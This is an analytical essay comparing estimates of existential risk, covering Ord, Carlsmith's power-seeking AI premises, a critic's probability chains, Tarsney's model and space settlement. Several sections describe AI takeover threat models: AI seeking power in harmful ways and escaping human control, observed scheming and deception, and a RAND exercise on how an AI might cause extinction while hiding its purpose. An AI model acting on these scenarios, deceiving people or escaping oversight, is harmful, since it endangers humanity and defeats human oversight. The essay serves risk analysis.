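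Ord cautioned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent. Aird thought even this was too precise for such a subject. The error can also be much larger in one direction, since an estimate of 10 per cent could be a hundred times too high but at most ten times too low.

In 2017, Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the chance that an engineered disease would cause full human extinction "extremely low", as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report. Their judgement differs from Ord's 1 in 30, perhaps partly because Ord also counts collapses from which civilisation never recovers.

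### What had changed by 2024

In his 2024 talk, Ord declined to give new numbers. He said he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. He did give the direction of change for each of the four main dangers.

Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were heading well below the worst of the standard scenarios, on which many of the direst predictions relied. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The old range left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C of warming, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. Ord distinguishes between people's cuts to emissions, which made the world safer, and the research on warming, which showed that the world had always been safer than people feared.

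Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. One of Ord's reasons for the original 1 in 1,000 was that scientists knew of no way a war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction, but larger arsenals would weaken that reason.

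He found the outlook for pandemics mixed. Laboratories had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, faster than experts had expected. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, scientists continued to make pathogens more dangerous to study them, and language models might help people with bad intentions do the same.

The news about AI was mixed too. The most advanced systems were now language models, which learn from human writing. They weren't inherently agents (systems that act to achieve goals), so the scenario in Ord's book no longer applied to them directly. They had also learned a lot about human values, although making a system adopt those values is a separate problem. Governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but some of the world's largest companies were now racing each other to develop AI.

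Estimates this coarse can obscure important changes. If the AI risk had doubled to 20 per cent, Ord could still have described that risk as within a factor of ten of his original estimate, but the total risk would have risen from about 1 in 6 to more than 1 in 4.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Ord didn't show how he arrived at his 1 in 10. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a calculation that readers can change. It covers one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems, which take power from humanity by 2070. He divided this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. In the table, "such systems" means those described in the first premise.

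| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what power over people would allow it to do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
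| Some of those in use seek power in harmful ways, for example by causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and called it "highly-unstable". Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the result to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Yet few people could say whether the third premise is 40 or 50 per cent likely. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

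The original 5 per cent estimate doesn't contradict Ord's 10 per cent. Ord's estimate covers a century that ends 50 years later, and it may include other kinds of AI disaster.

Some critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes almost anything look unlikely. People who are unsure tend to choose middling probabilities. If six claims each deserve 95 per cent and a cautious forecaster gives each 80, the product is 26 per cent instead of 74. Forecasters can also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already escaped control and done enormous damage, so people have found them hard to make safe and have used them anyway. Stopping them may be much harder in that world than it seems today. A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

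One reply is that Carlsmith wrote the conditions into the premises and limited his conclusion to one kind of disaster, so other routes to catastrophe would add to the 5 per cent. He also included an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps. The conditions also don't always raise the risk. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make the fifth premise less likely. People can also overestimate the probability of a story in which every step sounds plausible if they don't multiply the probabilities of the steps together.

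Readers who suspect that six small judgements misled Carlsmith can check his estimate by making two larger ones. His numbers imply a 21 per cent chance that the first three premises are all true and, if they are, a 25 per cent chance that the last three are too. A reader who finds either figure far too low has reason to doubt the 5 per cent as well.

### The AI estimates since ChatGPT

Carlsmith's revision came six months before the release of ChatGPT, and Ord's 1 in 10 is older still. More recent assessments haven't settled the matter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Ord's figure is therefore not unusual in the field, although ÓhÉigeartaigh and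 Higgins add that many research leaders think such outcomes highly unlikely.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND Corporation, doubted that such percentages were much use for making policy, but he didn't think it absurd that AI could kill everyone. He also noted that developers were trying to build more autonomous systems and had observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. Ord's reassurance that language models need not be agents therefore depends on developers not turning them into agents.

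The title of a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the question of whether top existential risk estimates were "50,000 times too high". The post applied the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest of a set of uncertain estimates tends to be too high. This is a reason to suspect the highest figure in a list like Ord's, though how much to reduce it depends on how large the errors are and what one believed beforehand.

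### A critic's much smaller numbers

One critic of *The Precipice* used the same method as Carlsmith, multiplying probabilities along a chain, and got far smaller results. The critic considered AI and engineered pandemics, the two largest specific dangers on Ord's list, and estimated the chance of each within a century. For AI, the chain has four steps:

- AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything exists within a century: 50 per cent.
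- It gains enough power to dominate humanity: 10 per cent.
- It has a reason to do so: 10 per cent.
- It kills everyone, or keeps control for good and greatly reduces humanity's prospects: 10 per cent.

The product is 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times smaller than Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. Almost all of the gap comes from the last three steps. Making the first step certain would only double the result, but raising each of the other three from 10 to about 58 per cent would give Ord's estimate.

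The critic defended the low numbers by arguing that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Ord had mentioned Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as people who gained a large share of the world's power. The critic replied that none of them was among the greatest minds of his time. They rose by inspiring loyalty and fear and by taking over organisations that mostly already existed, which would be difficult for a machine without a body. The critic also argued that not every AI would be a relentless maximiser, since people often settle for what is good enough and a machine might too. A machine that can make its own decisions might also change its goals, so its control over humanity might not be permanent.

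These objections show that each step could fail, but not that each has a 90% chance of failing. Some are also weaker now than when they were made. The critic doubted that deep learning could generalise beyond single tasks, at a time when programs that played computer games were among the leading examples. A single language model now handles a great variety of tasks. The deceptive behaviour that Vermeer mentions also makes it harder to be confident that an AI would lack a motive. The argument that control might not last has held up better, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do today.

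For engineered pandemics the critic's result is smaller still. The chain has five steps:

- A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible: 1 per cent.
- Someone becomes able to make it within a century: 10 per cent.
- Someone produces and releases it: 20 per cent.
- Public health measures fail in every major country: 10 per cent.
- Treatments and vaccines come too late: 10 per cent.

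Multiplying these gives 0.0002 per cent, or 1 in 500,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than 16,000 times larger, although the critic rounded the ratio to 10,000.

The 1 per cent contributes most to the gap. The critic took the Zaire strain of Ebola, which kills about 90 per cent of the people it infects, as the deadliest known disease that spreads readily between people. If 7,000 survivors are enough to continue the species, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity to cause extinction. Improving one property of a virus may weaken another. When researchers adapted a deadly bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, none of the ferrets infected through the air died during the experiment.

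Discovering a new kind of threat can change this input quickly. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins explain that the biologists feared such bacteria would escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Someone persuaded by this might raise the 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The product would then be 0.01 per cent, still more than 300 times below Ord's figure. The rest of the gap comes from the chances that someone would release the pathogen and that every defence would fail.

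The probabilities for the last two steps may be too low because the critic treated the steps as roughly independent. A pathogen that could kill everyone would presumably be hard to contain and treat. If treatments and vaccines were sure to fail whenever public health measures did, the risk would be ten times higher. Critics of Carlsmith's method raise the same problem, which is worse here because the inputs are so small.

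The critic's pandemic figure also covers only extinction, whereas Ord's includes permanent collapse. The critic didn't claim the numbers were very reliable either, and offered them mainly to show how large the disagreement was. The advantage of the critic's numbers over Ord's is that a reader who rejects one step can replace it and recalculate.

### Starting from comparable cases

Another approach starts with how often similar things have happened and adjusts from there. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected sets of events comparable to the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the arrival of a much more intelligent species, earlier threatening inventions and defects in consumer products. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which cases he used and how he combined them.

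If AI resembles other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, his weighted average over 50 years is about 0.005 per cent. If it resembles humans arriving among other animals, the average is 6.7 per cent, and the most alarming case in that set is the 67 per cent of large animal species that died out after people reached them. Using the geometric mean of the same cases, which gives less weight to a few very high values, reduces the 6.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Past inventions offer little direct help because none of them has killed everyone, so an estimate based on them depends heavily on the starting assumption and on which inventions one counts as having seemed threatening.

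Each side of a dispute can therefore choose the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff accepts this but thinks the exercise still shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. Someone who is very worried about AI on this evidence has to rely mostly on what humans did to other species. He also estimated that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of humanity's resources. People could therefore lose a great deal of control even if extinction is much less likely.

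### How reliable are the methods?

Beard and colleagues judged the methods behind the 67 published claims they reviewed by how well each method uses the available evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, whether small research groups can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy. They found no single best method. The easiest methods to apply, such as abstract arguments from humanity's place in history, did very badly on the other three criteria.

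Estimates can differ greatly even when the calculation is simple. Researchers who alter flu viruses to study them could start a pandemic if someone in the laboratory caught the virus and the safety measures then failed to contain it. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated this risk by multiplying the probabilities of the two events, and so did the virologist Ron Fouchier, who had led the ferret experiment. Their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Ord and the critic differ much less on pandemics, even though the laboratory calculation has only two steps and laboratories keep records of infections.

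Estimates for rare natural events vary too. Robert Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is popular among existential risk researchers, but many volcanologists think it is too pessimistic. Beard and colleagues complain that researchers in the field often repeat poorly made estimates when better ones exist. They recommend wider use of structured methods for questioning experts, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts give their estimates, see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This can expose a mistake that only one expert has noticed, but it can't supply evidence that all the experts lack.

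### What would it take to kill everyone?

Vermeer recounts in Scientific American that he and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI that wanted to kill every human could succeed, and which methods would work. They did not estimate probabilities. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease and changes to the climate.

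They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000, the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed would most likely leave survivors. Burning the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. This supports Ord's low figure for nuclear war, at least as far as extinction is concerned. Still, one group of researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mainly through famine, although other modellers expect less soot and milder effects. The survivors would also be less able to cope with any further disaster.

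Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. This directly challenges the critic's 1 per cent figure, which concerned a single pathogen. The greatest obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI would have to find and kill them too.

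Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some of them last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet too hot for humans. An AI would have to do this without international monitors noticing. Neither of Ord's estimates for the climate and the environment seems to account for deliberate heating.

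Vermeer's team therefore couldn't uphold its hypothesis, but it judged that extinction would be very hard to cause and found no way for it to happen by accident. An AI would need to make extinction its goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team didn't estimate the probability that an AI would have all four capabilities, though Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create one that did, perhaps unintentionally.

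These requirements are stricter than Carlsmith's, because an AI could take power from humanity permanently without killing everyone. An AI that met them all could keep running after the last human died, and might settle other stars.

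## How does a risk per century become a chance of failing in the long run?

A million years is 10,000 centuries, so even a perfect estimate of this century's risk would cover very little of the time that a large cosmic future needs. The hazard rate is the chance of terminal catastrophe in a given century, for a civilisation that has survived until then. Call it h₁ for the first century, h₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then:

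P(survive n centuries) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The same rule converts yearly risks into risks per century. A risk of 0.2 per cent a year leaves a 99.8 per cent chance of surviving each year. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 per cent, so the risk is about 18 per cent a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century is equivalent to about 0.18 per cent a year.

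The examples below use 1 in 6 as the hazard rate for the first century. This is a simplification, because some of the catastrophes Ord counts would leave successors able to settle other stars.

### Constant and falling risks

The chance of long-run survival depends much more on what happens to the risk later than on where it starts. All four cases in this table begin at 1 in 6:

| Risk after the first century | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive a million years | Survive for ever |
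|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 80 million | Effectively 0 | 0 |
| Falls slowly: 1 in 12, 1 in 18, 1 in 24 and so on | 60% | 41% | 19% | 0 |
| Falls by a quarter each century | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If no single century brings certain catastrophe, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the risks from all future centuries add up to a finite total. When the risk halves each century, the total is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 and so on, which never exceeds 1/3. A constant risk, however small, adds up without limit. So does the slowly falling risk in the second row, although it still leaves a 19 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

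A constant risk per century could be low enough to allow a large cosmic future, because that future has to last for millions of years, not for ever. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 0.007 per cent a century, or 1 in 14,000. At 0.1 per cent a century, the chance of lasting that long is only about 1 in 22,000.

Ord's numbers imply that he expects the risk to fall. He gives a 1 in 6 risk for the first century and an even chance of eventual success, so if humanity gets through that century, it still has about a 40 per cent chance of failing later. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the chance of failing would reach 40 per cent after about three more centuries and keep rising. A risk that fell by a quarter each century would fit both of Ord's numbers if catastrophe were the only way to fail. He also allows for disappointing futures without a catastrophe,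 so he must expect the risk to fall faster than that.

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that the present situation is unsustainable because humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom. Over the next few centuries, he expects humanity either to act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, to lose its long-term potential permanently. The arithmetic supports him in one respect, since a civilisation that faces a 1 in 6 risk every century is unlikely to avoid catastrophe for long.

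### The time of perils

The time of perils is the hypothesis that risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that species on many worlds might discover science and soon have the means to destroy themselves. Some would set limits on what they may do and survive, while others would perish.

The philosopher David Thorstad is the main critic of this hypothesis. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he called it "probably false". In a later version of the argument, *High risk, low reward* (2023), he concluded more cautiously that it is "not well supported".

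He mainly argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. Humanity then survives for (1 − r)/r further centuries on average, which is four if the risk is 20 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk prevents a catastrophe with probability f × r. A world that gets through this century is worth v/r on average, counting this century. Multiplying the two gives the action's expected value, f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk from 20 per cent to 10 is worth no more than halving it from 2 to 1, because a world at high risk probably has a short future even if it survives this century.

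If the risk per century is high, assuming that the future gets better or bigger doesn't make reducing that risk astronomically valuable. Suppose the value of a century grows with the cube of time. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 75 million times if it is 0.2 per cent. Thorstad concludes that anyone who believes both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable must also assume the time of perils.

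Thorstad models the hypothesis as N centuries of high risk followed by a permanently lower one. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a risk of 20 per cent per century and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life. (Thorstad's text gives 160, but his formula and table give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same action is worth a tenth of a century. He compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

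The model can also be used to estimate the chance of a long future. The table below applies it to the chance of getting through the dangerous period, at 20 per cent a century, and then lasting another million years:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 0.1% a century | Later risk 0.01% | Later risk 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.003% | 24% | 58% |
| 5 centuries | 0.001% | 12% | 30% |
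| 10 centuries | 0.0005% | 4% | 10% |
| 20 centuries | 0.00005% | 0.4% | 1% |

A large cosmic future is therefore likely only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Reducing the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent is a 2,000-fold cut.

### Why the risk might fall

Technology has made the present dangerous, and future technologies will probably be more powerful, which is a reason to expect more danger. Anyone who expects the risk to fall therefore has to explain what will reverse the trend. Thorstad examines three explanations: wiser institutions, spending on protection, and settlement beyond Earth.

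Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He considers unity as an example. A government that cared about everyone would be responsible for 20 times as many people as the government of a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, so it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. For China or India, which each contain more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

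The argument about unity is weaker than it looks because it puts a limit only on how much more a united world would care about extinction, and the risk could fall for other reasons. A world without rival powers might have almost no risk of nuclear war or an arms race, even if it spent nothing extra on safety. But unity alone would do much less to stop a small group from releasing an engineered disease.

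Thorstad thinks that one of the best arguments for the time of perils comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled a society that divides its workers and research between consumption, C, and safety, H. The risk at any time is:

risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ, ε and β are constants. The risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, extra consumption improves their lives less and they have more to lose, so the best policy is to put more and more effort into safety. Aschenbrenner proved that, if the benefit of extra consumption falls fast enough and ε isn't much larger than β, this policy eventually drives the risk down exponentially, though the risk might rise for several centuries first. When risk falls exponentially, it adds up to a finite total over all future time, so humanity would have a real chance of lasting billions of years.

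Thorstad raises three objections:

- Consumption isn't the main source of danger. Most people who think the risk is high worry about AI and engineered diseases, which depend on advances in technology. Aschenbrenner's proof might not hold if technology drives the risk.
- Research on safety can be dangerous. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks such research would be a bad idea.
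- Societies may not follow the best policy. Every country benefits when another country pays for the world's safety, so each has a reason to spend too little, and elections reward quick results.

The first two objections show that the proof is inconclusive, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. A society can also decline to build an asteroid deflector if the device is more dangerous than the asteroids. The objection about policy is the hardest to answer, because Aschenbrenner's result describes what a society should do. His model includes some impatience about the future, but not rivalry between countries or short election cycles.

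A fourth explanation for a lasting fall in risk is that a government or AI system might gain and keep enough control to suppress every other danger. Thorstad mentions this in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. This leaves a large gap in his argument, since Ord attributes more than half of this century's risk to AI. The danger from AI may also be greatest when people first build systems more capable than themselves, in which case humanity would face most of that risk only once.

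Even so, getting past AI wouldn't be enough. If the dangers are independent, removing Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from his total of 1 in 6 leaves a risk of about 7 per cent a century. If humanity faced the full 1 in 6 in the first century and 7 per cent in each later one, it would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and a 0.04 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. The system in control would have to remove nearly all of the other dangers too. It would also be a single point of failure, and it could keep a tyranny in place as easily as a good society.

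### Would distant settlements fail independently?

Sagan, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the businessman Elon Musk have all argued that humanity should settle other worlds to survive. An asteroid or supervolcano that ruins one planet won't ruin the others. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in a century, the chance of all ten failing in the same century would be 1 in 10 billion. The surviving settlements could also resettle the failed ones.

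This calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that settlements face independent risks. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each century of a disaster that destroys every settlement at once. The total risk per century can then never fall below 1 in 1,000, no matter how many planets people settle. At that rate, civilisation would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

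Thorstad argues that the most important risks would destroy settlements across the Solar System together. The settlements would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 for the century. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI system that had taken control of Earth, and people who released a deadly disease on Earth might be able to carry it to other planets. Some writers, including Daniel Deudney, think settling space would increase the risk because the settlements might fight each other.

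Ćirković replies that distance would help once people had spread to other stars. If nothing can travel faster than light, settlements many light years away might have years to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere. How much warning they get depends on how fast the disaster spreads. Suppose a hostile fleet sets out for a settlement ten light years away. News of its departure takes ten years to arrive. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes 20 years, so the settlers have ten years to prepare, but one travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light arrives only about five weeks after the news. Harmful software or a dangerous idea sent by radio would arrive at the same time as the news.

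Thorstad accepts that distance might eventually protect our descendants but thinks this protection is many millennia away. If he is right about the timing, humanity would first have to survive those millennia without it. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity has a 16 per cent chance of surviving the first millennium. Settlement can't end the time of perils if most civilisations die out before it happens, though whether people could reach other stars much sooner depends on engineering and motives.

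### When nobody knows the rate

The chance of a long future can be substantial even if the true risk never falls. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The expected risk for the first century is about 10 per cent. If civilisation survives ten centuries, the forecaster should become much more confident that the low figure is correct, and the expected risk for the next century falls to about 2 per cent.

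The chance of surviving a million years is then about 18 per cent, almost entirely because the risk may have been low all along. Applying the 10 per cent average to every century would instead put that chance near zero. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney makes the same point about his own model, in which a constant but unknown rate has the same effect as a rate that falls over time.

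The same reasoning applies to the time of perils hypothesis. Someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely, and otherwise expects high risk for ever, can put the chance of a long future at no more than 10 per cent. Thorstad's objections are reasons to lower that probability, but it would have to fall almost to zero before a long future became as unlikely as it is under constant high risk.

### How Tarsney combines risk and growth

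Tarsney uses his model to compare spending $1 million on a public health programme, which he assumes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on work to prevent extinction. He counts the benefits of the extinction work only from the year 3022 onwards, when he assumes that humanity begins to settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light.

The grant can matter in that period only if it helps civilisation to survive until 3022. Its effect then lasts until some later event cancels it, which Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A later catastrophe would cancel the benefit by destroying the civilisation that the grant had saved. A new intelligent species on Earth, or the arrival of aliens, would cancel it in a different way, because there would then have been a civilisation even without the grant. The value of the grant is:

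value = p × ∫ [value on Earth + value per star × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

The grant raises the chance of survival until 3022 by p. The number of stars settled by time t is n(t). If cancelling events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). People who expand in every direction at a steady speed fill a sphere, so n(t) grows with the cube of time. However small r is, e^(−rt) eventually shrinks faster than n(t) grows.

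Tarsney chose a very low value for p. He assumed that if humanity spent all its labour for a thousand years on preventing extinction, it would improve its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A $1 million grant pays for two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 in 100 trillion. He also assumed an average of 300 million people per star.

The table gives his results as multiples of the value of the health programme. The last column adds the chance that no cancelling event happens in a million years:

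| Cancelling events per year | Value if humanity settles the stars | Value if it stays on Earth | No such event in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | Effectively 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | Effectively 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.5 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 | 99% |

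If humanity settles the stars, a grant to prevent extinction is worth more than the health programme when the rate is below about 0.000135 a year. This is one event every 7,400 years, or about 1.3 per cent a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 a century implies a yearly rate more than 13 times higher, so the grant would be worth less than the health programme if the present risk continued for ever. Below the threshold, while people are still spreading through the Milky Way, a rate ten times lower makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable.

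Passing this threshold doesn't make a large cosmic future likely. At the threshold, the chance of a million years without a cancelling event is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. For an even chance, the rate of such events would have to be about 200 times lower. Almost all of the grant's value at the threshold comes from the first 75,000 years of settlement. Tarsney therefore shows that preventing extinction could be worthwhile even if civilisation will almost certainly end long before it has lasted millions of years.

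The gap between value and likelihood widens when Tarsney allows for uncertainty. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars, and a further 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is then as low as one in a million a year, the grant is still worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. But nearly all of this value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and he worries that relying on such small probabilities may be a kind of fanaticism.

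Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry argue that Tarsney's treatment of uncertainty depends on an unjustified assumption about the expected value of settling space, which makes the grant look better than it is. They also object that his model assumes the grant's effect lasts for a thousand years before anything can cancel it. The threshold therefore applies only to a civilisation that has already survived the period most forecasters worry about. Tarsney defends the constant rate partly because a time of perils would probably be largely over by 3022. He also notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of today's greatest dangers, so new ones may replace any that humanity learns to control.

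If humanity never leaves the Solar System, no cubic growth offsets the risk, so the threshold falls to about one event every 83 million years, more than 10,000 times stricter. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that rate.

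## Would a civilisation that survives settle other stars?

Tarsney's figures for interstellar settlement assume that it begins in 3022. This requires settlement to be physically possible, a surviving civilisation to become capable of it, and somebody to choose to go and keep going. In the formula for the chance of a large future, factor B covers the first two conditions and factor C includes the third.

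Nobody has settled another star system or sent a working machine to one. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, moves at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. The case that settlement is possible therefore relies on calculations.

### How a civilisation could do it

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how humanity could send machines to every galaxy within reach. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task a person can do.

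Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with self-replicating probes like the ones Bostrom imagined. Robert Freitas designed one in 1980 whose self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to reproduce. Natural replicators can be much lighter. For example, an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on 30 grams for their replicator, including the AI and the manipulator arms, and kept 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

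The energy comes from the Sun. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet and send the material into orbit as mirrors. Each batch takes five years to process, and its mirrors then power faster mining. Growth is exponential, so the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

Magnetic launchers then fire the probes, which saves them from carrying fuel for the launch. They still need fuel to slow down when they arrive. The rocket equation gives the amount:

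speed lost = c × tanh(u × ln(launch mass / final mass))

Here c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of c. The launch mass grows exponentially with the speed that the probe has to lose, so weaker fuels suit slower probes:

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
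| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The paper's title comes from the fusion case. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

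Most of these steps are far beyond anything people have done:

| Step | Closest achievement so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Store the probe's instructions | Researchers wrote 5.27 megabits into DNA at a density that would fit the plan | A copy that lasts for ages in space |
| Copy a machine from raw rock | NASA produced a design for a self-copying lunar factory in 1980 | A working one |
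| Collect a large share of the Sun's power | Solar panels run spacecraft | Mining and manufacturing beyond Earth |
| Launch at half the speed of light | Electromagnetic guns reach a few kilometres a second | Speeds tens of thousands of times higher |
| Slow down on arrival | Fission reactors work on Earth | A rocket with exhaust at several per cent of light speed |
| Survive the journey | The Voyager probes have lasted more than 40 years | Machines that last for millions of years |

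Armstrong and Sandberg thought their assumptions about rockets and dust were the weakest. If the fission rocket's exhaust were half as fast, the launch mass would rise from 35 tonnes to about 32 million tonnes. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. Ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies from about 40 to hundreds of trillions.

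The dust problem may be worse than Armstrong and Sandberg allowed. They left out shielding and assumed that each probe could fold up in flight until its front measured one square centimetre. A 15-tonne rod of solid iron with a front that small would be 19 kilometres long. A probe with a front of one square metre would meet 10,000 times as many grains, and no realistic number of spares would make up for that. The heavier probes would need a shield, such as the disposable one that Armstrong and Sandberg suggest could fly ahead.

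A large cosmic future doesn't require settling other galaxies, since the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would reach the nearest star in just over 40 years. A grain of dust would have to be about 1,200 times heavier to do the same damage at that speed as at 99% of the speed of light. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion, a 500-tonne replicator would weigh about 1,650 tonnes at launch, including the fuel it needs to brake from a tenth of the speed of light.

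Launching it would take roughly two and a half years of the world's present energy use, which the mirrors made from Mercury would supply in about 12 millionths of a second. Whether settlement is feasible therefore depends mostly on whether a civilisation first builds large, automated industry in space. With that industry, a small group could launch a ship that would otherwise be a project for the whole world.

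### How long the opportunity lasts

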